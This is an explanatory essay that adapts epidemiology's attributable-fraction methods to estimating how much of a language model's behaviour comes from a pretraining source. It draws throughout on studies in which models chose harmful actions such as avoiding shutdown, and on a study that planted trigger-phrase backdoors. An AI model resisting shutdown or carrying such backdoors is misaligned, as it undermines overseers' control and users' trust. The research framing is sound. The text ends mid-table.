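# Estimating how much of a model's behaviour comes from a given pretraining source, with methods from epidemiology

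## The question and the two fields it draws on

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, mostly in a first stage of training called pretraining. When a model behaves badly, people often blame part of that collection, such as a particular forum or novels in which machines turn on their makers. Blaming a source implies that it caused some amount of the behaviour. Suppose a model chooses a harmful action in 45 of 100 test scenarios. How many of the 45 are due to text about dangerous AI in its training data?

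*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the 45 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which had to choose between two actions in each scenario. The answer to the question could be nearly all of the 45, none of it, or even a negative number if training on text about dangerous AI had made the model more careful.

Since the early 1950s, epidemiologists have worked on a question of the same form, which is how many lung cancer deaths are due to smoking. They answer it with the attributable fraction. "Due to" has several possible meanings, but the plainest one carries over easily to models. A model's behaviour rate is the proportion of its responses that show the behaviour. The attributable fraction is the behaviour rate with the text minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. If the same training without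 the text would have produced a model that chose the harmful action 36 times in 100 instead of 45, then 9 of the 45 harmful choices, or a fifth, are due to the text. The 36 is invented for this example. The real rate is hard to get because measuring it requires training a second model without the text.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The text used for this is called the pretraining corpus. Most developers don't publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens from about 3.9 billion documents. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic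 PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. Web text makes up at least as large a share of other open corpora, ranging from 77% to 100% in the four mixes that *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares.

A pretraining source is any definable part of such a corpus, for example one website, one genre, or all the text on one subject. Text about dangerous AI is a source of the third kind. It appears in news stories, fiction and academic papers, so a table of corpus contents doesn't list its share. Its frequency on the internet doesn't give its share either, because filtering and deduplication can change the proportions. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering out junk and removing duplicates.

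Developers mix the documents, so text from any one source is normally scattered throughout the training run. Most documents are used about once. Olmo 3's smaller version made a single pass over its corpus, and the models of the previous generation made between 1 and 1.5 passes, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). These figures are averages, and repetition varies considerably between sources. Ettinger and colleagues expanded 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to 152 billion in the final mix, using each token about four and a half times on average. They cut their general web pool from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers expanded 16.35 trillion tokens to about 23 trillion by repeating some of the text. A model's exposure to a source therefore depends on the developer's choices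 as well as on how much of the text exists.

All of this text acts on the same parameters. Each update to the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, combines the errors from about 4 million tokens, so a forum post, a chemistry paper and some Python code can all change the model in the same step. The full run takes roughly 1.5 million steps. At the end, no separate block of parameters holds what the model learned from the forum posts, so nobody can remove that block and see what remains. The effect of a source also depends partly on what the model has already learned from other text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that text which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned something else.

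Other training stages follow pretraining. For Olmo 3, the first was midtraining, which used a further 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. Next came a short stage on long documents, and then post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In post-training, the team trained the model first on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The stages before post-training took more than 90% of the computing power, but post-training can still change behaviour a great deal, so a behaviour rate should be reported with the training stage it applies to. The 45 in 100 is for a model that had not yet gone through post-training, and the share for the finished assistant could be different.

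### Smoking and lung cancer

The epidemiological measures are easiest to see in a two-by-two table. In *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, Rosen (2013) imagines a million men of whom 19% smoke, the proportion among Canadian men. Rosen applies death rates from a long-running study of British doctors: 2.33 lung cancer deaths a year per 1,000 men who smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, and 0.17 per 1,000 lifelong non-smokers. The table below shows the results for one year, to within rounding.

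| | Died of lung cancer | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 442 | 189,558 | 190,000 |
| Non-smokers | 138 | 809,862 | 810,000 |
| All men | 580 | 999,420 | 1,000,000 |

Each row's risk is its number of deaths divided by its total, which gives 2.33 per 1,000 for smokers and 0.17 for non-smokers. Subtracting the non-smokers' risk from the smokers' gives the risk difference, 2.16 extra deaths per 1,000 smokers. Dividing the smokers' risk by the non-smokers' gives the rate ratio, 13.7, which epidemiologists usually call the relative risk.

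The attributable fraction can be calculated among the exposed or across the whole population. If the smokers had died of lung cancer at the non-smokers' rate, 32 of them would have died instead of 442, so 410 deaths were due to smoking. Among the exposed, the fraction is 410 out of 442, or 93%. In the whole population it is 410 out of 580, or 70.7%, because the denominator also includes the 138 deaths among non-smokers. American data give nearly the same result for the exposed. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues, 2023) puts a 60-year-old white man's chance of dying of lung cancer within ten years at 0.3% if he has never smoked and 3.8% if he smokes, and the fraction calculated from those figures is 92%.

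In 1953 the epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula that yields the population version without a table of deaths:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population with the exposure and RR is the rate ratio. If an unexposed person has a risk of 1, an exposed person has an extra risk of RR − 1, which averages p(RR − 1) over the whole population. The formula divides this excess by the total risk, 1 + p(RR − 1). For the million men, the excess is 0.19 × 12.7 = 2.413, and dividing it by 3.413 gives 0.707, the 70.7% in the table.

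Levin's formula remains popular because its two inputs are often available when individual records are not. The population fraction it gives depends on how common the exposure is. With the same rate ratio of 13.7, Rosen gets 55.7% for Cameroon, where 9.9% of men smoked, and 89.0% for Greece, where 63.6% did. A large fraction does not necessarily mean a large number of deaths. Heart disease has a rate ratio of only 1.6 in the same example, and smoking accounts for 10.6% of the deaths from it in the Canadian case. But heart disease is so common that this fraction amounts to 737 deaths, against 410 from lung cancer. Shares of a model's behaviour are also hard to interpret without the two rates behind them. Nine tenths of a behaviour that appears in 1 of 1,000 responses is 0.9 responses per 1,000, while one tenth of the behaviour that appears in 45 of 100 is 45 per 1,000.

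When the table is applied to a language model, its rows are two models, one with the source in its corpus and one without, and its columns count responses with and without the behaviour. A population can include both smokers and non-smokers, but a single model has either trained on the source or not. For the model under investigation, p is therefore 1, and Levin's formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR, the attributable fraction among the exposed. In the invented example, the rate ratio is 45/36 = 1.25, and 0.25/1.25 is again a fifth. Using the source's share of the corpus as p would be a mistake, because a source that makes up 1% of the corpus still acts on the whole model and could account for more than 1% of the behaviour.

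### Confounding, and why randomisation removes it

The BMJ statistics note *Population attributable fraction* defines the population measure as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected if nobody had the exposure. Its example is an early estimate by Richard Doll, who helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer. Doll had 11,189 observed cases and 1,875 expected ones, which gives a fraction of 83%. O can be counted, but E has to be estimated, because nobody has observed the same population without the exposure. Calling the excess cases "attributable" to the exposure is therefore a causal claim that they would not have occurred without it.

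Epidemiologists usually estimate what would have happened without an exposure by looking at people who do not have it, such as non-smokers in a study of smoking. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike in whatever affects the disease, and often they are not. A confounder is something that affects both the exposure and the outcome, creating or distorting an association between them. Alcohol is a well-known possible confounder for smoking and bowel cancer. In *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005) found 81.9 deaths from bowel cancer a year per 100,000 cigarette smokers and 52.5 per 100,000 lifelong non-smokers. But smokers also tend to drink more, which might explain the difference. The British doctors in the study had reported their drinking in its last 23 years, so Doll and colleagues could compare smokers and non-smokers with similar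 drinking habits. After this adjustment, some association between smoking and rectal cancer remained, though with the smaller numbers it was no longer quite statistically significant.

*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) uses a small invented population to show how far a confounder can shift an estimate of the attributable fraction. In this population, 45% of people have high blood pressure. People who take little exercise are more likely to have high blood pressure, and are also more likely to develop the disease for other reasons. High blood pressure multiplies the risk of disease by 1.5 among both active and inactive people. But the risk ratio between everyone with high blood pressure and everyone without it is 1.83, because the first group contains a larger share of inactive people. Eliminating high blood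 pressure would reduce the share of the population with the disease from 15% to 12%, so the true attributable fraction is 20%. Levin's formula gives 27% when used with the raw ratio of 1.83.

Even with the correct ratio of 1.5, Ferguson and colleagues get 18.4% from Levin's formula, slightly below the right answer of 20%. The formula assumes that everyone has the same starting risk, but the people with high blood pressure would have been somewhat sicker than average even without it. The formula is guaranteed to hold only when there is no confounding, a condition that *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* also stresses. An alternative formula from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen multiplies the proportion of sick people who had the exposure, 60% here, by (RR − 1)/RR, which is one third. This gives the correct 20%, but the unconfounded ratio must already be known.

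Comparisons between language models from different developers can lead to the same error. Suppose one company's corpus contains more text about dangerous AI than another's, and its model chooses harmful actions more often. The corpora will also differ in many other ways, and the models may differ in size and post-training. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Even good records of where the training data came from do not show what caused it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, uses an artificial corpus in which every item is labelled with the process that generated it. The paper still holds that only an intervention can show whether a process caused a behaviour.

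Randomisation is the standard remedy. If researchers assign the exposure by coin toss, then drinking, exercise, income and any factors nobody thought to measure have no influence on who gets it. The two groups can still differ by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large they might be. Nobody could randomly assign men to smoke for forty years, so studies of smoking had to rely heavily on adjustment. Researchers who train language models are much better placed because they choose the corpus. They can choose documents at random, or train twice with the same settings and change only the source. The main remaining concern is then the randomness of training itself.

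### Three ways to get evidence

The most direct way to estimate a source's contribution is to train the model again with the source removed or replaced, which is called an ablation, and compare how often the two models show the behaviour. This takes a lot of computation. The base training of Olmo 3's larger version took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors.

Influence scores avoid the second training run. An influence score estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. Researchers compute it from gradients, which the training algorithm uses to determine which way to move each parameter.

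Corpus statistics take even less compute. Researchers count something in the training text, such as how often two terms appear together, and check whether the count correlates with the model's behaviour. Confounding can distort these results, much as it could in the early studies of smoking and bowel cancer.

All three belong to a field called training-data attribution, where the attributable fraction is not yet a standard measure. No published study appears to have applied it by name to a pretraining corpus. A November 2026 position paper by Matlin and colleagues sorts the field's claims by which of five questions they answer: which data contributed, what might explain the contribution, whether the relationship predicts new outcomes, whether a change to the data helps, and how the data shape the model's internal computation. None of the five is about what proportion of a behaviour a source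 accounts for. Studies in the field often report behaviour rates from which this proportion can be calculated with simple arithmetic. However, the researchers have not reported or defended a proportion obtained this way, and its margin of error has to be calculated separately.

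## Stating exactly which share is wanted

The two behaviour rates in an attributable fraction are undefined until the researcher decides what counts as one subject (a prompt, a fact, a document or a whole training run), which prompts the model answers, what scale to measure the behaviour on, and what text replaces the source.

These choices can change the answer a lot. Tice and colleagues trained one model that chose the harmful action in 45% of scenarios and another, on a corpus with most of its text about AI filtered out, that did so in 31%. The share due to the filtered text is (45 − 31)/45, also 31%. Other reasonable comparisons in the study give shares as high as 91%. All these shares are calculated from the study's published rates.

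### One model is one subject

The smoking table has a million subjects, so chance differences between individual men largely cancel out, but a trained model is a single subject. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) defines the effect of a training stage as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome if the stage took place and Y(0) is the outcome if it did not. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for any finished model. The same is true of any one smoker, but epidemiologists average over thousands of smokers and non-smokers. A researcher who compares one model trained on the source with one trained without it has, in effect, one subject in each group.

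The 45% comes from 2,671 scenarios. If these were independent subjects, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be about one percentage point. But the same parameters produce all the answers, so a chance difference in training can shift many of them together. For example, the order in which a run draws its documents may leave a model slightly more inclined towards the harmful action. Adding scenarios would measure that shift more precisely but would not add independent subjects.

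For a claim about the behaviour rate, the subject should be the training run. The researcher repeats one recipe with several seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), both with and without the source, and compares the average rates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes work on how a dataset changes the whole spread of outputs that this randomness produces over many runs. The spread matters because a source could leave the average almost unchanged and still make one run in ten much worse.

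Smaller units suit other questions. The unit is the prompt if the question is why a model gave a particular response, and it can be a fact if the question is what the model knows. A corpus may mention one town in thousands of documents and another in three, so a single run contains many facts with different exposures. Comparing them shows how the number of mentions affects recall, but not how removing a whole website from the corpus would affect the model. Influence scores usually take one document as the unit, and Matlin and colleagues warn that the scores of separate documents do not add up to the effect of the group.

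### Which prompts, and on what scale

The 2,671 scenarios draw on blog posts, podcast transcripts and similar material about AI safety. Tice and colleagues also had 1,503 scenarios based on textbook chapters. The two models chose the harmful action in 39.6% and 21.7% of these, so the share due to the filtered text is 17.9/39.6, or 45%. The models and the filtered text are the same as before, and only the questions have changed. Each share describes only its own set of questions. In both sets, the harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown, is one that would help an AI system pursue almost any goal. Few users ask an assistant about such actions, so estimating the share for ordinary conversations would require a sample of those conversations.

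The share also depends on whether it is calculated from rates or from odds, which statisticians often prefer. The odds of a harmful choice are the number of harmful choices divided by the number of harmless ones. With the unrounded rates of 44.7% and 30.9%, the odds are 0.81 and 0.45, and their ratio is 1.81. Putting this ratio into the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives 45%, whereas the ratio of the rates gives 31%. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn that the formula works with an odds ratio only to the extent that it approximates the ratio of the risks. The two ratios are close when a behaviour is rare and move apart as it becomes more common. On the log-odds scale, a difference between models still makes sense but a share does not, because zero stands for a rate of 50% and dividing by the log-odds therefore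 doesn't give a proportion of anything.

Influence scores usually measure the log-probability of a response, which changes smoothly as the parameters change, unlike a count of harmful choices. But averages of log-probabilities can be badly misleading about rates. In an invented case with two prompts, the probability of a harmful response to the first is 0.8 with or without the source. For the second, it is 0.1 with the source and 0.001 without. Without the source, the behaviour rate falls from 45% to about 40%, so the source's share is 11%. The average log-probability falls by as much as if the harmful response had become ten times less likely on both prompts, which suggests a share of 90%, because an already uncommon response to the second prompt became very rare.

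Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on science questions, including some examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. They then used influence scores to look for those examples. With one scoring method, measuring influence on the average log-probability of the whole response gave a detection score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got about 0.1. Measuring influence on only the answer token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability, gave 0.87. Most of a response is explanation, so averaging over all of it dilutes the signal from the answer. These were fine-tuning examples, but the same dilution could affect any behaviour that depends on a few words of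 a long response.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing text

There are several ways for a model to be "without" a source. Matlin and colleagues distinguish three changes to the training data. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, f is the measure of behaviour, θ stands for the parameters of the actual model, and the brackets after θ show what changed in training:

- Removing a document z: f(θ(−z)) − f(θ), taken over the randomness of training.
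- Reweighting z: the slope of f(θ(ε)) at ε = 0, where z has a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1.
- Replacing a mixture of data w with another mixture w′: f(θ(w′)) − f(θ(w)).

A document that raises the behaviour gives a negative number for removal and a positive slope for reweighting, so the meaning of the sign depends on which change was estimated. An estimate for one of these changes does not by itself justify a claim about another.

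Matlin and colleagues cite *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) for this distinction. The paper starts from the average prediction error over N examples, which training minimises, and subtracts ε times the error on one example, so that ε = 1/N removes the example entirely. An influence function, the classic kind of influence score, measures how the best parameters begin to move at ε = 0 and extends that movement in a straight line to ε = 1/N. The result agrees well with real retraining for simple models such as logistic regression, but often doesn't for neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that in neural networks the scores come much closer to a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing the example while holding the model's predictions near where they were.

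The straight-line approximation is a bigger problem for a whole source than for one document. In the earlier invented example, the model chose the harmful action 45 times in 100 with the source and 36 times without it. Suppose most of this effect comes from the first small part of the source, so near the full amount, reducing the source's weight by 1% lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Extending that slope to a complete cut predicts a fall of 2 points, or a share of 4%. Retraining without the source would lower the rate by 9 points, or a share of 20%. Both shares are right, but the first describes trimming the source slightly and the second describes dropping it. The two changes can disagree even when their effects are computed exactly. Li and colleagues did this for a small image classifier and found that removing examples ranked them differently from giving them more weight.

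For a large source, the relevant change is usually replacement. A person who doesn't smoke needs nothing in place of cigarettes, but removing a tenth of a corpus means either ending training sooner or filling the gap with other text. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap with second copies of documents that had passed the filter. Their 31% is therefore relative to more of the same web text. They also trained a model on the filtered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. That model chose the harmful action 4.2% of the time, and measured against it, the share due to the original text is 91%. Matlin and colleagues treat the replacement data and the training budget as part of any claim.

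Epidemiology has the same problem, though this isn't visible in its formulas. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) discusses disputed estimates of how many deaths are due to obesity, and argues that better data and models can't settle what such a fraction means until someone says which intervention would reduce obesity. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect on their death rates.

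### Writing down the ideal trial first

Epidemiologists have a procedure for making these choices in advance, called target trial emulation. As Anderson (2024) describes it in *Invited commentary*, researchers first define a hypothetical randomised trial, then design their observational study to match it and analyse the data in a way that tries to mirror random assignment. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* credits the framework to Miguel Hernán and James Robins, who proposed it in 2016, and lists what the trial's protocol must contain. The table applies that list to the text about AI.

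| Part of the protocol | A trial of the text about AI |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Training runs of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, all with one recipe |
| Strategies to compare | The full corpus, or the same corpus with other web text in place of the flagged documents; equal numbers of tokens, from the first step to the end of midtraining |
| Assignment | A coin toss for each run, and a new seed each time |
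| Follow-up | Until the end of midtraining, before any post-training |
| Outcome | Proportion of the 2,671 scenarios in which the model picks the harmful action |
| Causal contrast | Average rate with the text minus average rate without it, divided by the average rate with it |
| Analysis | Comparison of runs, with a margin of error based on how much runs differ |

Filling in the table settles all four choices. The eligibility row makes the training run the unit, the outcome row fixes the prompts and the scale, and the strategies row specifies the replacement. The table also fixes the training stage, so a researcher who wanted the share for a finished assistant would have to extend the follow-up and specify what post-training both groups receive. Tice and colleagues' experiment is close to this trial, but it has only one run in each group, which is too few to estimate the margin of error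 in the last row.

The exercise is more useful when nobody can run the trial, for example when the only evidence is a comparison of models from two companies. Checking the comparison against each row of the table reveals its faults, which medical research suggests are easy to overlook. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by the study's own design. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 2025 reporting guideline that asks researchers to state each part of the target trial and how they emulated it with their data.

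A protocol can't make up for limits in the data, though. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment. For language models, this is a reason to run a small version of the trial, if the budget allows, instead of imitating a large one with observational data.

### Extra cases and cases the source contributed to

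Even a perfect trial leaves one ambiguity in "due to". Greenland and Robins imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with 18 if they had not been exposed. The excess fraction counts only the cases that would not have occurred within those 20 years without the radiation, so it is 6/24, or 25%. The etiologic fraction counts every case in which the radiation played a part.

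The etiologic fraction could be anything from 25% to 100%, depending on how radiation works. Suppose it brings every leukaemia forward by five years. Without it, the last six cases would have fallen outside the 20 years, but all 24 men fell ill earlier than they would have, so the etiologic fraction is 100%. If radiation instead causes mutations in six men and does nothing to the rest, the etiologic fraction is 25%, the same as the excess fraction. Both mechanisms produce the same counts, so we would need knowledge of the biology to distinguish them, and a larger study would not help. The two fractions can even be 100% and zero. In the nineteenth century, rabies killed everyone who developed symptoms, so its etiologic fraction for those deaths was 100%, but they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so by then its excess fraction is zero.

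A behaviour can appear earlier or later in training, although a model's responses have no date of onset. Suppose a model learns a slur from a forum in the first tenth of its training run, and would otherwise have learned it from other websites by the halfway point. Removing the forum would then make no difference to the finished model, so the excess fraction is zero, even though the model did learn the slur from the forum. The excess fraction could be 100% if measured on a copy of the model saved early in training.

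Ablations estimate the excess fraction. To estimate the etiologic fraction, a researcher would need to know how the text produced the behaviour inside the model, which is the counterpart of the missing biology. If a source never prevents the behaviour, the excess fraction is a minimum for the etiologic one. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that the usual methods will generally underestimate the etiologic share by an unknown amount. For a developer deciding whether to filter a source, that hardly matters, because the excess fraction is what filtering would change. It matters more to someone assigning blame or compensation, since a website could have contributed to every instance of a behaviour and still have an excess fraction of zero. (Two such websites would each look harmless by this measure, which complicates dividing a share among sources.)

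Greenland and Robins add that an attributable fraction describes only a particular population. The gene for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. Where everybody's diet is low in it, the gene's share of such disability approaches zero. Similarly, a text's share can depend on the other text in the corpus. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI to both corpora, the model with the ordinary AI text chose the harmful action 9.2% of the time and the model without it 4.2%. The addition raised the ordinary AI text's share of harmful choices from 31% to 54%, although the number it accounts for fell from about 14 in 100 to 5. On the textbook questions, the same addition lowered the share from 45% to 32%.

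### The probability that one response was due to the source

A share of 31% does not mean that each harmful response has a 31% chance of being due to the source. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. Two rates are not enough to calculate it, but they do set limits. If there is no confounding, which an experiment with random assignment ensures, then

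(R₁ − R₀)/R₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(R₁, 1 − R₀)/R₁

where R₁ is the rate with the exposure and R₀ the rate without it. If R₀ is the larger, the lower limit is zero. For rates of 45% and 31%, the lower limit is 0.14/0.45, or 31%. The upper limit is the smaller of 0.45 and 0.69, divided by 0.45, which is 100%.

The range is this wide because the rates don't reveal which scenarios changed. If the model picks the harmful action in 45 of 100 scenarios with the source and 31 without it, the net increase is 14 whichever scenarios the 31 are. If the 31 are all among the 45, the source changed the model's choice to the harmful one in 14 scenarios, and 14/45 is 31%. If the 31 are all among the other 55, none of the 45 harmful choices would have occurred without the source, and the source also prevented 31 harmful choices elsewhere.

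Tian and Pearl show that the range narrows to a single value if we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. The probability of necessity then equals the attributable fraction, 31%. This assumption is plausible for cigarettes and lung cancer but doubtful for text about dangerous AI, because an article about a machine that resists shutdown may also explain why resisting is wrong, and so could prevent the behaviour.

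Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a person's illness if the rate ratio is above 2, since the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. The ratio here is 1.45, so these rates neither establish nor rule out that a given harmful response was more likely than not due to the text.

More detailed data can narrow the limits. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows how to do this with measurements of other characteristics of the subjects. For prompts, one such characteristic could be the topic. Suppose 50 of the 100 scenarios concern shutdown, and the model picks the harmful action in 40 of these with the source and 10 without it. In the other 50, it picks the harmful action in 5 with the source and 21 without it. The totals are still 45 and 31, but now at least 30 of the 45 harmful choices must be due to the source, so the lower limit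 rises from 31% to 67%. Researchers have also extended the theory beyond yes-or-no variables, so it could handle several amounts of a source or several kinds of response. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for these cases, and *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that such limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions or data.

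A researcher can also give the same scenarios to both models and count how often only the one trained on the source picks the harmful action. Medicine has no equivalent check, because nobody can observe the same man both as a smoker and as a lifelong non-smoker. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so this count is possible for the models behind the 45% and 31% figures. Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds will usually disagree on some scenarios too, so a researcher would first have to measure how much disagreement arises by chance.

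### Sources that lower the behaviour

If a model behaves worse without a source than with it, the attributable fraction is negative. This happened with the text about AI when Tice and colleagues used a different test, a personality questionnaire covering narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The model trained without the AI text scored worse than the one trained with it. Their explanation is that the model had learned little about how an AI system is supposed to behave, so its answers moved towards random guessing. The same source can therefore have a positive attributable fraction for one unwanted behaviour and a negative one for another.

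Negative shares are hard to interpret because they have no lower limit. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered corpus lowered the rate of harmful choices from 44.7% to 9.2%, so the attributable fraction for these documents is (9.2 − 44.7)/9.2, or −386%. Epidemiologists avoid such numbers by dividing by the rate without the protective exposure. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* defines the preventable fraction as the share of observed cases that would disappear if the whole population received a treatment. For the model trained without these documents, this fraction is (44.7 − 9.2)/44.7, or 79%.

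For the model that did train on the documents, the same 79% is the prevented fraction, the proportion of expected harmful choices that the documents prevented. In a human population the two fractions usually differ, because some people already receive the treatment and others don't.

A researcher should check what replaced a source before calling it protective. If novels about murderous robots replaced a cooking forum, the rate of harmful choices might well rise. The forum would then get a negative share, even though it had not made the original model any safer.

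## Measuring how much of the source the model was exposed to

Researchers studying smoking can ask each man how many cigarettes he smokes. A corpus of several billion documents has no equivalent record of exposure, so before comparing any rates, a researcher has to define the source, find its text automatically and count it. A mistake in any of these steps changes the estimated share of the model's behaviour that comes from the source.

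### Defining the source

Researchers can define a source by its origin, subject, genre or stance. For text about dangerous AI, these definitions cover different documents. A definition by origin might cover one forum where people discuss AI safety. A definition by subject would cover every page about AI, including the manual for a chess program. A definition by genre might cover science fiction, much of which has no AI in it. A definition by stance would cover any text that treats AI as a threat, wherever it appears.

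Origin is the easiest to apply, because every web page has an address. But there are far too many sites to sort into useful groups this way. In a web corpus of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. The address is also a poor guide to what visitors write on a page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages, and about 72% of the comments tested survived conversion to plain text. A reader's opinion about AI can therefore enter a corpus under the address of a newspaper or a recipe site.

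However exposure is defined, the effect and the amount of exposure must be measured for the same text. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns against combining a rate ratio from heavily exposed people with a count that includes lightly exposed ones, and the same mistake is easy to make with a corpus. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems, making up about 1% of the training data, the rate of harmful choices rose from 45% to 51%. They had written those documents around the test scenarios, so the effect may not apply to ordinary text about AI. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the ordinary corpus as AI-related. Multiplying the six-point rise by 9.3 would attribute about 56 points to the flagged text, which is more than the entire 45% rate without the synthetic documents.

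Even with a consistent definition, measuring exposure crudely can distort the estimate. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* cites a case in which researchers applied Swedish results to the American population. They estimated an attributable fraction of 25% when they recorded exposure as yes or no, and 15% when they used three levels.

### Finding the text

The easiest tool to use is a blocklist, a list of words used to flag documents. Tice and colleagues' list flagged any document containing a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI". More ordinary words, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a second listed word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The list also removed some documents that weren't about AI, such as a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers accepted such losses because they wanted to miss as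 little AI text as possible. The 31% share calculated from their results is therefore attributable to everything the list flagged, including many pages about science, software and military matters, and not only to frightening stories about AI.

A classifier uses the whole text instead of isolated words. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics (such as Politics or Health) and one of 24 formats (such as News Article or Creative Writing), making 576 combinations. They drafted the categories, had a language model with 405 billion parameters label sample pages, and revised the definitions where its labels were uncertain. Labelling a whole corpus with that model would take too much compute, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels, first on a million labels from a smaller model and then on 80,000 from the large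 one.

On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. In the worst categories, agreement was 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. These figures measure agreement with another model and leave out the 14% of pages where the large model was unsure of the topic, so agreement with careful human readers could be lower.

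Fixed categories let different researchers compare results. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used WebOrganizer's categories to group influence scores for Olmo 3. But WebOrganizer has no category for AI. It labels each page with only its most prominent topic, so text about dangerous AI would be scattered across Science & Technology, Entertainment, Politics and other categories. The labels also don't record a page's stance, and they suit only some kinds of document. Matlin and colleagues could apply them to 1.10 billion of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the Olmo 3 corpus (87%), leaving out program code, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and arXiv papers.

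A language-model judge is the most flexible tool for measuring stance. It reads a document and answers a question such as whether an AI system in it behaves badly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a judge that looks for harmful examples in post-training data, and that found more of them when the researchers also gave it forecasts of the behaviour the data would cause. Forecasts are useful to a developer cleaning a dataset, but they make an estimated share hard to interpret. If the judge selects text for its predicted effect, the source is then defined as whatever text seemed likely to cause the behaviour, and the result no longer measures how much text about AI contributed.

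### Counting the dose

The dose is the number of source tokens that the model processed, divided by all the tokens it processed. Source tokens have to be counted after filtering and deduplication, and counted again each time they are repeated in training. Suppose a forum supplies 40 billion tokens to the crawl, filtering and deduplication leave 5 billion, and the developer uses each of these twice in a run of 1,000 billion tokens. The model then processes 10 billion tokens from the forum, so the dose is 1%. Matlin and colleagues removed repeated documents before computing influence scores so that no document would count more than once, but a researcher measuring dose has to include the repeats.

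A source's measured share also depends on the unit. Graf and colleagues give Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data as 0.067% of documents, whereas Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04% of the tokens. Training on the whole corpus a second time would double the count of source tokens without changing their proportion, so it helps to report both.

### What an imperfect filter removes

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a filter. Recall is the proportion of the source's text that it flags, and precision is the proportion of the flagged text that really belongs to the source. Suppose a filter has 80% recall and 50% precision, and the source makes up 1% of a corpus of 1,000 billion tokens. In billions of tokens, the result is:

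| | Source text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 8 | 16 |
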